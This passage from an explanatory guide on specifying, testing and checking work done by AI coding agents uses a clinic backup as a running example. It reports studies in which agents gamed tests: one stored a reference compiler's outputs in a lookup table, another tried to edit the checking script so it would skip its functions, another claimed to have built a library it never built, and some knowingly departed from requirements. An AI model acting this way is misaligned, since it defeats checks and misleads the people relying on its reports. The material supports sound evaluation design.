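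Contest problems are easier to formalise than most commissions in one respect, because they already contain every rule and the agents only have to translate them. A clinic manager's draft has gaps, and a faithful translation would preserve them. The formal text would also be harder for the manager to read. If somebody formalises part of a specification, the manager should ask for examples of what the formal version accepts and rejects, and judge those instead of the formal text.

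### Faulty checks written by experts

People who know the field also write checks that don't fit the task. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, contains 500 problems that reviewers selected to exclude flawed ones. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems.

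Most of these flaws made the benchmark reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. One test tried to load a helper function called "get_annotation", so correct submissions without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour that the description didn't mention. One of OpenAI's examples is a task based on a repair that fixed three faults. The description mentioned only one, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

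The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that a strong model found difficult. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The selection also made the audit more likely to find tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work, because accepted bad work counts as a success and the sample left out problems with consistent successes. The audit of this benchmark that Krentsel and colleagues cite looked for tests that accept bad work.

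OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which had similar faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the audit covered the 731 tasks in the public part of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, and traces the problems to the tasks' origin in real software projects. A separate audit, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tests required the exact class names of the original code, which a builder could only guess or remember.

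Developers who write a test after solving a problem may not notice which of their own choices they have built into it. An author's checks can have the same fault, as when the requirement for a nightly file ruled out continuous copying. To find such requirements, the manager can ask an adviser to describe a good delivery that would fail the specification, as well as a bad one that would meet it.

### Choosing a method and using an adviser

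The best method for each part of the clinic's goal depends on who can judge it, which the manager worked out in the sorting table. The times here are rough guesses for a commission of this size:

| Part of the goal | Suitable method | Cost | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses at most one day of bookings | Examples to approve or reject | About an hour of the manager's time | Situations that neither the manager nor the adviser imagines |
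| The clinic works again within four hours | Questions about spare computers, passwords and who is on duty | One or two hours, plus time to find out the answers | Answers that turn out to be wrong in a real breakdown |
| Nothing leaks | Two advisers separately list everyone who could read a backup, and a security expert resolves the differences | A second adviser and the expert's fee | Ways of reaching the files that both advisers overlook |

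A formal specification and a proof make sense where a mistake would do serious damage and the rule is short enough to examine thoroughly. The rule about who may read a backup might qualify if the builder were developing the access system from scratch. A small clinic that buys established storage software would probably do better to spend the money on the security review.

The manager may be no better at judging an adviser than at judging the backup. The manager should therefore ask for cases in which the specification would produce a bad result, rather than for an overall opinion, which is of little use from an adviser of unknown competence. For example, an adviser might point out that a backup without telephone numbers would pass under the current wording. The manager can check this by reading the requirement, without having to trust the adviser.

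The manager can also test the adviser with a known fault. The three original requirements are suitable, since an empty file with the right date satisfies all of them. An adviser who finds nothing wrong with them is unlikely to be much help with the new version. This test is fairly easy, though, and someone who passes it may still know little about encryption, so the manager could repeat it with a fault that the security expert has explained.

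A second adviser helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. GPT-5.3-Codex missed 26% of the faults with its own specifications. Two advisers who each missed that share would both miss about 7% of the faults if their misses were independent, but still 26% if they always missed the same ones. A person and an AI system, or two experts with different training, are therefore a better pair than two copies of one model.

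### Examples for the clinic manager

The manager decides to test the requirements about lost bookings with examples. An AI system that won't build the backup is given the current specification and asked to imagine several different backups that would all meet it, find situations in which they would behave differently, and describe those situations without technical terms. For each situation, the manager can answer "acceptable", "not acceptable" or "don't know".

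| Situation | What one of the imagined backups does | Manager's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The disk fails on Tuesday at 3 p.m. | It restores the calendar as it stood on Monday at 11 p.m., without Tuesday's changes | Acceptable |
| An appointment has the note "needs an interpreter" | It restores the time and the patient's name but not the note | Not acceptable |
| Three patients cancelled on Tuesday morning, after the last copy | It brings their appointments back, and the appointment program immediately sends them reminders | Not acceptable |
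| A receptionist enters an appointment at 9 a.m. and a colleague deletes it by mistake at 4 p.m. | It copies the calendar only at night, so no copy ever contains the appointment | Don't know |

The second answer settles what the word "appointment" covers, which the manager had never thought to define. The third leads to a new requirement that the program send no messages after a restore until a receptionist has checked the calendar. For the fourth situation, the manager asks the builder what hourly copies would cost and postpones the decision. Without the option to answer "don't know", the manager might have committed the clinic to an expensive system or given up a useful safeguard without knowing the price.

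The first answer agrees with the goal of losing at most one day of bookings. If the manager had pictured a full waiting room and answered "not acceptable", that one answer would have excluded every system that copies the calendar only at night. The AI system should report such a contradiction with the goal before anyone changes the specification. The manager may have answered too quickly, or may realise that the clinic can't cope with losing a whole day of bookings.

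## Choosing which tests the builder sees and which are held out

The clinic manager can also use each approved or rejected example to test the finished backup, but must decide whether to give it to the builder. A builder who has a test can run it while working and correct mistakes early, but may deliver something that handles that test and little else. Authors can therefore split their tests into visible ones, which the builder can run or read while working, and held-out ones, which they keep back until the work is finished.

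### What a pass is worth

How much a pass tells the author depends on how often faulty deliveries pass too. Let b be the share of deliveries that work, t the share of working deliveries that pass, and f the share of faulty deliveries that pass. Of all deliveries, a share bt work and pass, and a share (1 − b)f are faulty and pass. The probability that a delivery works, given that it has passed, is

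P(works | passes) = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 deliveries work, and that working ones pass 95% of the time and faulty ones 10%. Then 475 working deliveries and 50 faulty ones pass, so a delivery that passes has a 475/525, or about 90%, chance of working.

Now suppose the builder has the tests and revises the work until it passes. The builder then repairs the faults that the tests detect and may leave all the others, so faulty deliveries pass much more often. If 90% of the 500 faulty deliveries pass, that makes 450, and the chance that a passing delivery is not faulty is only 475/925, or 51%, compared with the author's estimate of 50% before seeing any result.

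| Deliveries that work | Working ones that pass | Faulty ones that pass | Chance that a delivery works if it has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| 80% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% | 51% |

The third row accounts for revision also fixing some faulty deliveries. If revision raises the share that work from 50% to 80%, sharing the tests leaves the author much better off, but a pass still adds only one percentage point to the chance that a delivery works. In the last row, the job is so hard that one delivery in ten works, and a pass is weak evidence even if the builder has never seen the tests.

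A held-out test can recover much of the lost information. If a delivery from the second row also passes a test that only 10% of the faulty deliveries in that row would pass, the chance that it works rises from 51% to 91%.

All these percentages are invented, and an author will rarely know the real ones. The share of faulty deliveries that pass is the easiest to estimate, because the author can run the tests on deliberately bad deliveries, such as an empty backup file or the spoiled calendars used to test a specification. The estimate will probably be too low, because a builder's search can find faults that the author did not think of.

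*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study by the same researchers in which passing the visible test became a less reliable sign of success as agents kept revising. AI agents tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics chips. The visible test timed each program on its own, and the researchers separately measured whether the program sped up the training of a whole AI model. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds of revision to 57.8 after 100.

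### Features that fail when combined

SpecBench consists of 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a program that reads a common data format, and the largest is the core of an operating system. The researchers' reference solutions for these two tasks have about 1,500 and 110,000 lines. On average, a task has 59 visible tests, each of which exercises one feature, and 93 held-out tests, which mostly combine features. In the database task, the visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test combines all three in one query. The specification states that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

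Zhao and colleagues measured the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

In about 2,000 runs with several coding agents, visible scores were almost always close to 100%, while held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points lower than its visible scores, depending on the program that managed its successive attempts. Weaker models did about as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones, so an author who saw only the visible scores could not have told which models were stronger.

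The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines in the reference solution, and 100 points on tasks with more than 25,000. The researchers also fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds at a given size, and found that it rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. (The paper's abstract gives 28 and omits that the figure describes the worst runs.) The fit is weak, with an R² of 0.21 where 1 would be perfect, so the line can't predict the gap for a particular project. Zhao and colleagues suggest that bigger programs have more connections between their parts, but some small programs have difficult connections and some large ones divide easily into separate parts.

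Codex was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into machine instructions. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler on the same computer, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" recognised each test program and returned the stored answer, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

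Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program, AIDE, kept whichever attempt scored best on the visible tests, so it chose the table, even though the genuine compiler would have been a useful start.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature and never connected the pieces. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that its join code had produced.

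### A requirement without a test

Visible tests can also lead builders to neglect requirements that no test covers. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave coding agents a working data table for web pages and asked them to rebuild it with a different web toolkit as a library, meaning a set of parts that other programmers can use in their own applications. The original table served as the specification, so the agents had no description of its behaviour to misread.

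The researchers wrote 222 tests that operated the table in a browser as a user would and compared its behaviour with the original's. The original passes all 222. A browser can show a library's parts only inside some page, so the tests needed a demonstration page that used the library. Two agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.7 and the other on GPT-5.5, each did the job three times under each of three conditions:

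- The agent had no access to the tests, and the researchers scored the result afterwards.
- The agent could run the tests and see the name and result of each, but not the code. Its instructions called the tests "a development aid, not as the goal".
- The agent could run the tests in the same way, but its instructions lacked this warning and some of the advice on how to work.

In all 18 runs, the task description asked for reusable parts and ruled out an all-in-one demonstration. The researchers examined how each delivery handled selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving between cells. They recorded whether each function used the library's code or a separate copy in the demonstration page, and disabled parts that appeared unused to confirm that they were.

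| Condition | Claude's scores out of 222 | GPT's scores out of 222 | Runs with an unused or missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but seven had at least one part of the library that was missing or that the demonstration page never used. In one of GPT's runs, the agent delivered only a single 1,758-line file with no library, but reported that it had built the reusable parts. The other run scored 161. It was the only one in which the agent had the tests but never ran them, and it delivered a working library.

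Claude's work was also narrower with the tests in runs where the library survived. Without the tests, Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run and included the file programmers need to publish a library. It did neither in any of the six runs with the tests.

In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, this was an evaluation gap, since no test enforced the written requirement to build a library. Ma and colleagues don't call the behaviour reward hacking, because the tests were correct, but it is specification gaming in the wide sense.

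### Two examples from the customer

Few customers can write 222 tests. AgentSWE, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, is closer to the clinic manager's situation because the builder gets a written requirement and a few examples that a customer could have supplied. In each of its 25 commissions, a coding agent has to build another AI agent for one recurring job. The coding agent starts from scratch in ten commissions, adds abilities to an existing product in ten, and tries to improve the score on a given measure in five.

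For each of the first two kinds, the builder sees two example cases and can submit the work repeatedly for feedback on them. The researchers then freeze the delivery and run it on six other cases. These cases include conditions that the written requirement states but the examples don't cover. An AI model grades each result out of 100 against a list drawn from the requirement.

The best average was 19.1 for new agents and 31.6 for additions to existing ones. When builders of new agents finished with 90 or more on the visible cases, their agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. In the third group, no builder closed more than 5% of the remaining distance to the target on average, and 13 of 25 runs improved on their starting agent. Some of the delivered code looked complete but did nothing when it ran, and some builders claimed to have finished things when their own records contradicted this.

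### Gaming or inability

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, arguing that a program that followed the specification would pass both sets of tests. But a builder who honestly tries to make the features work together and fails will show the same kind of gap, because combinations are harder to get right. If each feature works in 95% of situations and the failures are independent, five features together work in only 77%, which gives an 18-point gap without any gaming. This can't account for the database's 65-point gap, but it could account for many smaller ones.

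Other findings in the same paper also suggest inability. Weaker models had larger gaps, and adding combination tests to the visible set made little difference on several tasks. The lookup table is still a clear case of gaming, because the agent had already shown that it could write part of a real compiler.

The average of 9.9 in AgentSWE also has several possible causes. A delivery gets no points if it fails to start or runs out of time, and the held-out cases deliberately cover conditions missing from the examples. Choosing the runs that scored highest on two cases also selects some lucky runs, which would have scored lower on any other cases. But luck is unlikely to explain a fall of 80 points, and the customer would have had no warning of it from the visible results.

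In the control condition of "Building to the Test", where the agents had no tests, both built libraries with all four parts, so the missing libraries in the other runs can't be due to an inability to build one. The agents could try out the original, so the task was not ambiguous, and the original passed the tests, so the tests were not faulty. In four runs, Claude combined a fully used library with a perfect score, so the two aims were compatible. GPT-5.5 never achieved both in the same run, so it may have been capable of either but not the two together.

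Seven runs with tests were affected and none without tests were, but this difference is weaker evidence than it looks. In the six runs without tests, no agent built a demonstration page, so none could have put a second copy of the library's work there. The three runs in which a part was missing altogether are better evidence. Two runs with the warning were affected and five without it, but that difference could be due to chance, and the instructions also differed in other ways. The study covers one table and two agents, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

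Commercial interests could also have influenced these studies. Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which sells optimisation agents, and some of them helped to develop AIDE. Their results don't make AIDE look good, since it chose the lookup table over the genuine compiler, but a company like this gains from attention to the problem. Ma and colleagues work at Microsoft, which owns the maker of the Copilot tool they tested. Independent replications would help, especially for the relation between gaps and project size.

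### How many tests to show

Visible tests help an honest builder. In the Microsoft experiment, agents that ran the tests scored at least 221, while those that didn't scored at most 189. But the scores came from those same tests, so they don't show whether untested behaviour also improved.

Showing the builder more tests has had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added combinations to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap for the compiler grew by 25. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one is worth about nine points. Zhao and colleagues think that more tests help a builder that is capable but lacks guidance, and can do harm when the task is too hard. In AgentSWE, held-out results stayed low even with more visible cases. None of these studies identifies the best number of tests to show or the best split.

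A reasonable rule is to show the builder at least one test for every requirement and hold out different cases of the same requirements, especially combinations. The visible test lets the builder check their understanding of the requirement, and the held-out cases show whether the solution works beyond that example. If a requirement is hard to test by example, such as "other programmers can reuse these parts", the author can say who will inspect the delivery and what they will look for, because the builder may otherwise treat the visible tests as the whole job.

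The author should also tell the builder that held-out tests exist and what they will cover, because a builder that knows about a check may give up a shortcut, as DeepSeek's model did. But this isn't enough by itself, because SpecBench announced the combinations in its specifications and the gaps still appeared.

### Held-out tests that add no new requirement

Held-out tests should check new cases of the requirements the builder was given, without adding new requirements. Experts have got this wrong in widely used benchmarks, where some tests could be passed only by using function names that no description mentioned. To guard against this, SpecBench uses held-out tests that combine features the specification already requires, and includes a reference solution that shows all of them can be passed.

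An author without a reference solution can write next to each held-out test the sentence of the specification that it enforces. If there is no such sentence, the author has to drop the test or add the requirement and tell the builder before work starts. Someone who hasn't seen a test's expected result can then try to work it out from the specification. If they reach a different answer, the specification is ambiguous, and a builder who interpreted it reasonably could fail the test.

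One of Zhao and colleagues' own cases shows how hard it is to keep tests separate. They ran SpecBench's compiler tests on Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Anthropic's Claude had written for another project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all its failures were on programs with mistakes in them, such as a call that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. A C compiler should reject these programs, but this one compiled them without reporting a problem.

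The tests used to develop the compiler contained only correct programs, so nobody had checked whether it rejected incorrect ones. The clinic's tests could have the same fault. If they contained only intact backups, the nightly test could pass them without ever having to report a bad one.

However, 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from that same collection. They were hidden from the agents in SpecBench but not from this compiler's developers, so half of the held-out score did not measure performance on hidden tests. Published tests may also be in an AI model's training data. Authors should therefore write their own held-out cases, or at least change the values in borrowed ones.

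### Why held-out tests wear out

A held-out test loses value each time the author uses it to send work back. Suppose that a faulty delivery has a 10% chance of passing, and that the builder submits a new faulty version after each rejection. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of n versions passes is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

After seven attempts it is 52%, and after 22 attempts 90%. An author who accepts the first version that passes is then back in the situation described in the second row of the table above, even though the builder never saw a test and learned nothing from the rejections.

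Real builders do learn from rejections, so the tests may stop being useful sooner. The agents in the Microsoft experiment got almost every tested behaviour right from the names of the tests and a pass or fail result for each. The author can slow this by describing the kind of fault ("a cancelled appointment came back") without identifying the record. Once a builder has seen the details of a held-out test, the test counts as visible, and the author needs a new one for the next attempt. The three experiments did not measure how many attempts a set of tests stays useful for.

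Another remedy is to generate fresh tests automatically. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu says that Centaur, a hardware company where he worked until 2013, had almost no hand-written tests and used about 1,000 machines to generate and run random ones. A builder can't memorise the answers to tests that haven't been generated yet, but the author needs a way to determine the correct result for each new test.

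### Using a working system as the standard

A system that already does the job can supply those answers. The author gives the old system and the new delivery the same input and compares what they do. Ma and colleagues used the original data table this way.

The developer Maurice Heumann took the comparison further in a project he reported in October 2026. He used AI agents to reconstruct the source code of the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from the finished program, a process called decompilation. According to IT之家's *3 个月、超 5000 亿词元*, a Chinese news report, four agents had rebuilt about 80% of the game's functions after a month. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps.

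The code was readable but wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild*, which quotes Heumann's own account, reports that the agents had misjudged how data was laid out in memory and invented or removed parts of the logic. One of the four agents was a reviewer, but it had no objective standard for accepting work and was influenced by comments the other agents left in the code to justify their changes. Trying to save the first month's work took longer than starting again would have.

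Heumann then had each function compiled with the compiler the game's makers had used, and a script compared the result with the original game byte by byte. Memory addresses can differ between two correct versions, so the script checked only that they referred to the same things. A function passed only if everything else was identical. After almost two more months, 99% of the functions were present and 83% matched. Heumann believes the rest behave correctly too, but his code is private, so outsiders can't check.

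Heumann could let the agents see this test because it covered every instruction in a function. A program can pass a test on a few chosen inputs by handling only those inputs, but passing this test meant matching the original throughout, which was the task itself. The agents still tried to get around it. They wrote machine-level instructions directly into the source code and tried to edit the script so that it would skip their functions. Heumann banned the first method and protected the script by having an automatic system compare its digital fingerprint with one stored separately. The strict test also let him use cheaper models that had produced very bad results without it.

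A perfect match shows only that the new system does what the old one does, including its mistakes. A system can match perfectly and still miss part of the goal. Lewis, in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, wants code that a developer of the time might plausibly have written, and code can match the original without meeting that standard. Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard after AI turns progress into a hollow* reports that the creator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, closed its public leaderboard after people began using AI to push up the percentages. The creator complained that the scene had become "a hollow numbers game".

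The builder may also use the trusted system to fake the work, as Codex did when it copied GCC's answers into its table. An author should therefore keep the system's answers to the held-out cases private, and disconnect the system when the new delivery has to work without it.

### Tests for the clinic's backup

The clinic's live calendar is already a trusted system that shows which appointments a restored copy should contain. The manager can export the list of appointments at the moment the backup job makes its copy, and compare the restored calendar with that list. A list exported a few hours later would make correct records look wrong, because patients would have booked or cancelled in between. The clinic's main computer stays off during the trial restore, which also prevents the delivery from reading the live calendar.

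For the visible tests, the manager gives the builder an invented calendar. Real appointments would disclose patients' names to someone who may not need them. The split could look like this:

| Requirement | Visible test | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| The restored calendar contains exactly the appointments of some moment in the last 24 hours | Restore 50 invented appointments | Restore the real calendar and compare it with the exported list |
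| Staff can look up the calendar as it stood on any of the last 30 days | Look up yesterday's calendar | On a date the builder doesn't know in advance, look up an appointment that someone later deleted |
| The program sends patients no messages after a restore until a receptionist has checked the calendar | Restore one invented appointment and look for messages | Restore an older calendar in which an invented patient has not yet cancelled, and look for a reminder |
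| A named person hears before opening time if staff could not restore the latest backup | Stop the backup job and read the next morning's message | Remove the job's permission to read the bookings and read the next morning's message |

Every held-out test follows from a sentence the builder already has. The last test recreates the fault that emptied the clinic's first backup, and it shouldn't surprise a builder who has read the table of assumptions.

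If the receptionists compare the records by eye, they can check only a sample. Let c be the share of restored records that are corrupt. In a large calendar, the probability that a random sample of n records contains none of the corrupt ones is

(1 − c)ⁿ

If 10% of the records are corrupt, a sample of 20 has a 12% chance of containing none of them (0.9²⁰). A few more minutes of checking, enough to raise the sample to 45, reduces that chance to less than 1% (0.9⁴⁵). Rarer faults need much larger samples. If 1% of the records are corrupt, a sample of 45 has a 64% chance of containing none of them, and it takes 299 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

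The sample has to be random, because receptionists who pick familiar patients may never choose an old or unusual record. But some faults affect so few records that a random sample will probably miss them. If the backup loses only interpreter notes, and one appointment in 200 has such a note, a sample of 45 misses the fault 80% of the time. The manager knows which kinds of records are unusual, such as repeated appointments, names with accents and bookings for two doctors at once, and can add some of each to the sample.

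If the receptionists choose records from the exported list and look for them in the restored calendar, they can find missing or altered appointments, but not cancelled ones that have reappeared. To find those, they have to choose records from the restored calendar and look for them in the list.

A small program could compare every record in both directions instead of a sample. Someone other than the builder should write it, and the manager should first run it on a calendar with a few deliberate mistakes to see whether it finds them. Checking a few records by eye would still be useful, because the program might compare names and times but ignore the notes.

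Even comparing every record can't show who else can read the files or how long a real recovery would take, and it covers only the backup that staff restored that day.

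## Checking the work while it is being done

An author who tests only the finished delivery finds a mistake after the builder has done other work that depends on it. Suppose the clinic's backup leaves out the notes on appointments. On the first day, the builder can correct this by changing the list of things to copy. Weeks later, the 30-day history, the nightly test and the restore instructions all depend on files without notes, and nobody can add the notes to the old copies. An author who can't read the builder's work can still avoid much of this by commissioning it in stages and trying out each result.

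### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when a coding agent keeps building on its own unchecked work. For their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, they cut the histories of 140 open-source projects into 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests. An AI model wrote each request from the tests that the project's developers had added at that point. The agent received the requests one at a time, each in a new conversation, and worked on the code left from the previous request. After every request, hidden tests checked both the new and the earlier behaviour, but the agent was not told the results.

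On average, ten agents completed 95% of requests when they got them singly, but only 51% of the chains ended with a project that passed every test. This comparison is less alarming than it looks. An agent that gets each request right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, gets all 20 right with probability

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

The agents completed just under 40% of the chains without missing a request or breaking an earlier test, so chance mistakes over 20 requests could explain the drop. (The 51% is higher because it includes chains in which the agent had fixed its mistakes by the end.) To find out whether one mistake leads to others, the researchers had to control what the agents were building on.

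### Agent-written code or unchecked mistakes

An agent could fail a later request because earlier agent-written code is hard to build on, or because that code contains a mistake. To test the first explanation, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project. The earlier code came from the developers in one version and from the agent in the other, where the agent had retried until its code passed the hidden tests. Agents succeeded about one percentage point less often on the agent-written code, and no model's success rate fell by more than four points.

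Mistakes made a much bigger difference. When five models continued from work that had failed the hidden tests, without knowing it, they failed the next request's own tests 27% of the time on average, compared with 9% after work that had passed. Requests that follow a failure may simply be harder, so the researchers also gave three of the models those same requests on the developers' correct code:

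| Model | Failures on the developers' correct code | Failures on top of its own unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

Harder requests account for about half of the rise for Claude Fable 5, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. They account for more than a third of the rise for GPT-6 Astra. For Kimi K3, the underlying mistake seems to explain the whole rise.

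In 38.5% of the chains' first failures, the new feature passed its tests and only something older broke, so an author who tried just the new feature would not have noticed the problem. In one project, GPT-5.6 added three labels that programmers can attach to a function to turn it into a command. Each label worked alone, and the next request was to make them work together. In a new conversation, GPT-5.6 looked up where the labels came from, found that they were "only just added in the latest commit", and concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve. Its change made the labels work together but broke two of them when used alone.

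Faulty tests in the benchmark probably caused some of the failures. An AI model re-examined doubtful cases and attributed 795 of the 4,787 failures (17%) to tests that contradicted the request or required more than it specified. Faulty tests matter less for the comparisons in the table, because the results in both columns come from the same tests. The benchmark is also limited to Python projects, most of them small.

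### Asking an agent whether the work is right

Authors who can't judge the work might ask the builder to test it, or another AI system to review it. The agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but this gave almost no protection. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests for their request 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Cuadron and Gupta explain that the agents tested what they had written, which was not always what the request asked for.

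Reviews were not much better. Each of ten models examined 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong, and could write and run its own tests. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong work, while OpenAI's three models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct work. OpenAI's models also accepted their own mistakes much more often than other models' mistakes. All the wrong work contained mistakes that an agent had already overlooked, so the reviewers might do better on more obvious ones, but an author most needs a reviewer to catch the mistakes that the builder missed.

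Agents can recover from a mistake when outside feedback reveals it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines runs of 20 to 200 steps and finds that software agents do not notice their mistakes but often recover because the programs they run give them detailed feedback. Agents that operate a computer through its screen notice their errors but get less feedback and stay stuck.

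### What a complaint from outside achieves

Cuadron and Gupta also tested the effect of minimal outside feedback. After each failed request except the last, they told the agent that verification had failed, without saying why, and let it try one repair. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59% on average, with gains from 1 point for GPT-5.6 to 22 points for GLM-5.3. After a successful repair, the next request failed about as rarely as it did after work that had been right from the start.

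The repairs also raised the share of chains in which an earlier test broke along the way, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the model. Each repair began in a new conversation, so the agent had to work out again how the code was structured before changing it.

A complaint that identifies the fault leads to more repaired mistakes than a general one. When Claude Opus 5.5 learned which tests had failed, it repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one attempt. With the bare message, it repaired 16.8% in one attempt and 28.8% in four. The clinic manager has no test names, but can write that "the interpreter notes are missing from the restored calendar", which should help similarly. More informative complaints also led to bigger changes, and 12% of those repairs broke something that had worked, compared with 7% after the bare message.

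The manager will sometimes complain about work that is correct. In a version of the experiment where agents kept their conversation, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most two points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the gain. Needless repairs did more harm when agents had to start a new conversation. If the manager isn't sure something is wrong, it is safer to ask the builder to explain it before requesting a repair.

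The 8-point gain came from a check that caught every fault the developers' tests covered. The manager's trials will catch fewer faults and won't catch a leak.

### Departures the builder has already accepted

Trying out each stage reveals a bad decision only after the builder has acted on it, but some bad decisions can be caught earlier because the builder knowingly chose them. Wang and Zhang use the term "specification satisficing" for cases where an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then takes one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. The agent can't see how its choice will be scored, so it isn't exploiting a test.

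The table applies the four kinds of reason to the clinic and gives the number of times two models reported each kind over 113 programming tasks:

| Kind of reason | What the backup's builder might decide | GPT-5.6-Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation: the words can also mean something else | An "appointment" is a time and a name, so the notes can stay out | 36 | 77 |
| Narrowed scope: some situations will never arise | Nobody books at night, so the job can lock the calendar | 22 | 95 |
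| Lowered standard: a weaker version is good enough | A calendar with nearly all the bookings will do | 19 | 32 |
| Perceived conflict: another requirement gets in the way | Daily copies might slow reception, so the job runs every other day | 13 | 23 |

An agent that reviews its own work usually still believes the reason that made the choice acceptable, so it is likely to accept the choice again. Wang and Zhang's method, SatisFix, instead asks the agent, as an adviser on the task description, where it means to depart from the text. The researchers compared it with three kinds of self-review, using GPT-5.6-Luna:

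| Method | Tasks solved, average of four runs | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 44.25% | $0.64 |
| The agent criticises and revises its work over several rounds (Self-Refine) | 46.24% | $2.02 |
| The agent checks its work against a list of requirements (DeCRIM) | 44.25% | $0.65 |
| The agent writes a program to check its work (ProgCo) | 46.24% | $0.81 |
| SatisFix | 50.22% | $0.90 |

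The researchers pose as the people who wrote the task and might revise it, to give the agent a reason to mention its departures. They then admit the pretence and say the task will not change. The agent has to list the alternatives to each reported choice before it settles on one.

This worked for the agent that had decided to merge all the data in the partly converted records. Acting as the adviser, it reported that the plan "violates a strict reading" of the instruction to preserve the converted fields and was the "simplest implementation". After rereading the text, it returned to its first idea of changing only the failed fields, and also found a way to keep the old error messages. This time the code passed all 69 tests.

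The question had brought no gain without the adviser's role. In another single run, Wang and Zhang kept the role but left out the second look at each choice. The agent solved 54 of the 113 tasks, compared with 56 for the full method, a difference too small to show that the second look helps. When they replaced both steps with a copy of the task description and a request to look for mistakes in the plan, the agent solved 50, one more than with no intervention, so rereading the text can't explain much of the gain. The gain came mostly from the 61 tasks where the agent had reported a departure of one of these kinds. The success rate on those tasks was 55.7% with the method and 47.1% without it, while the two rates were almost equal on the other tasks.

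The clinic manager wrote the text and is free to change it, so the manager can ask for such departures without a pretence. The manager should then tell the builder which sentences still apply. SatisFix includes this question only once and misses anything the agent decides later, so the manager should repeat it before every stage. A long list of departures is a warning sign. In the 36 tasks where DeepSeek's model reported three or more, it did worse with the method (44%) than without it (54%), possibly because too much of its plan already depended on them.

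### How long a stage should be

A stage of the work is useful to an outsider only if it ends in something he or she can try. For example, a manager can test whether a booking can be saved to the backup and restored, but not whether the database design is finished. The first stage should cover the part that most of the later work depends on.

Shorter stages catch mistakes earlier but need more trials. Suppose that the work consists of equal pieces, that each has a small probability h of containing a mistake, and that a trial costs as much as c pieces of work. If a stage has s pieces, a mistake is on average halfway through it, and the builder has to redo about (s + 1)/2 pieces. The extra cost per piece is then roughly

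c/s + h(s + 1)/2

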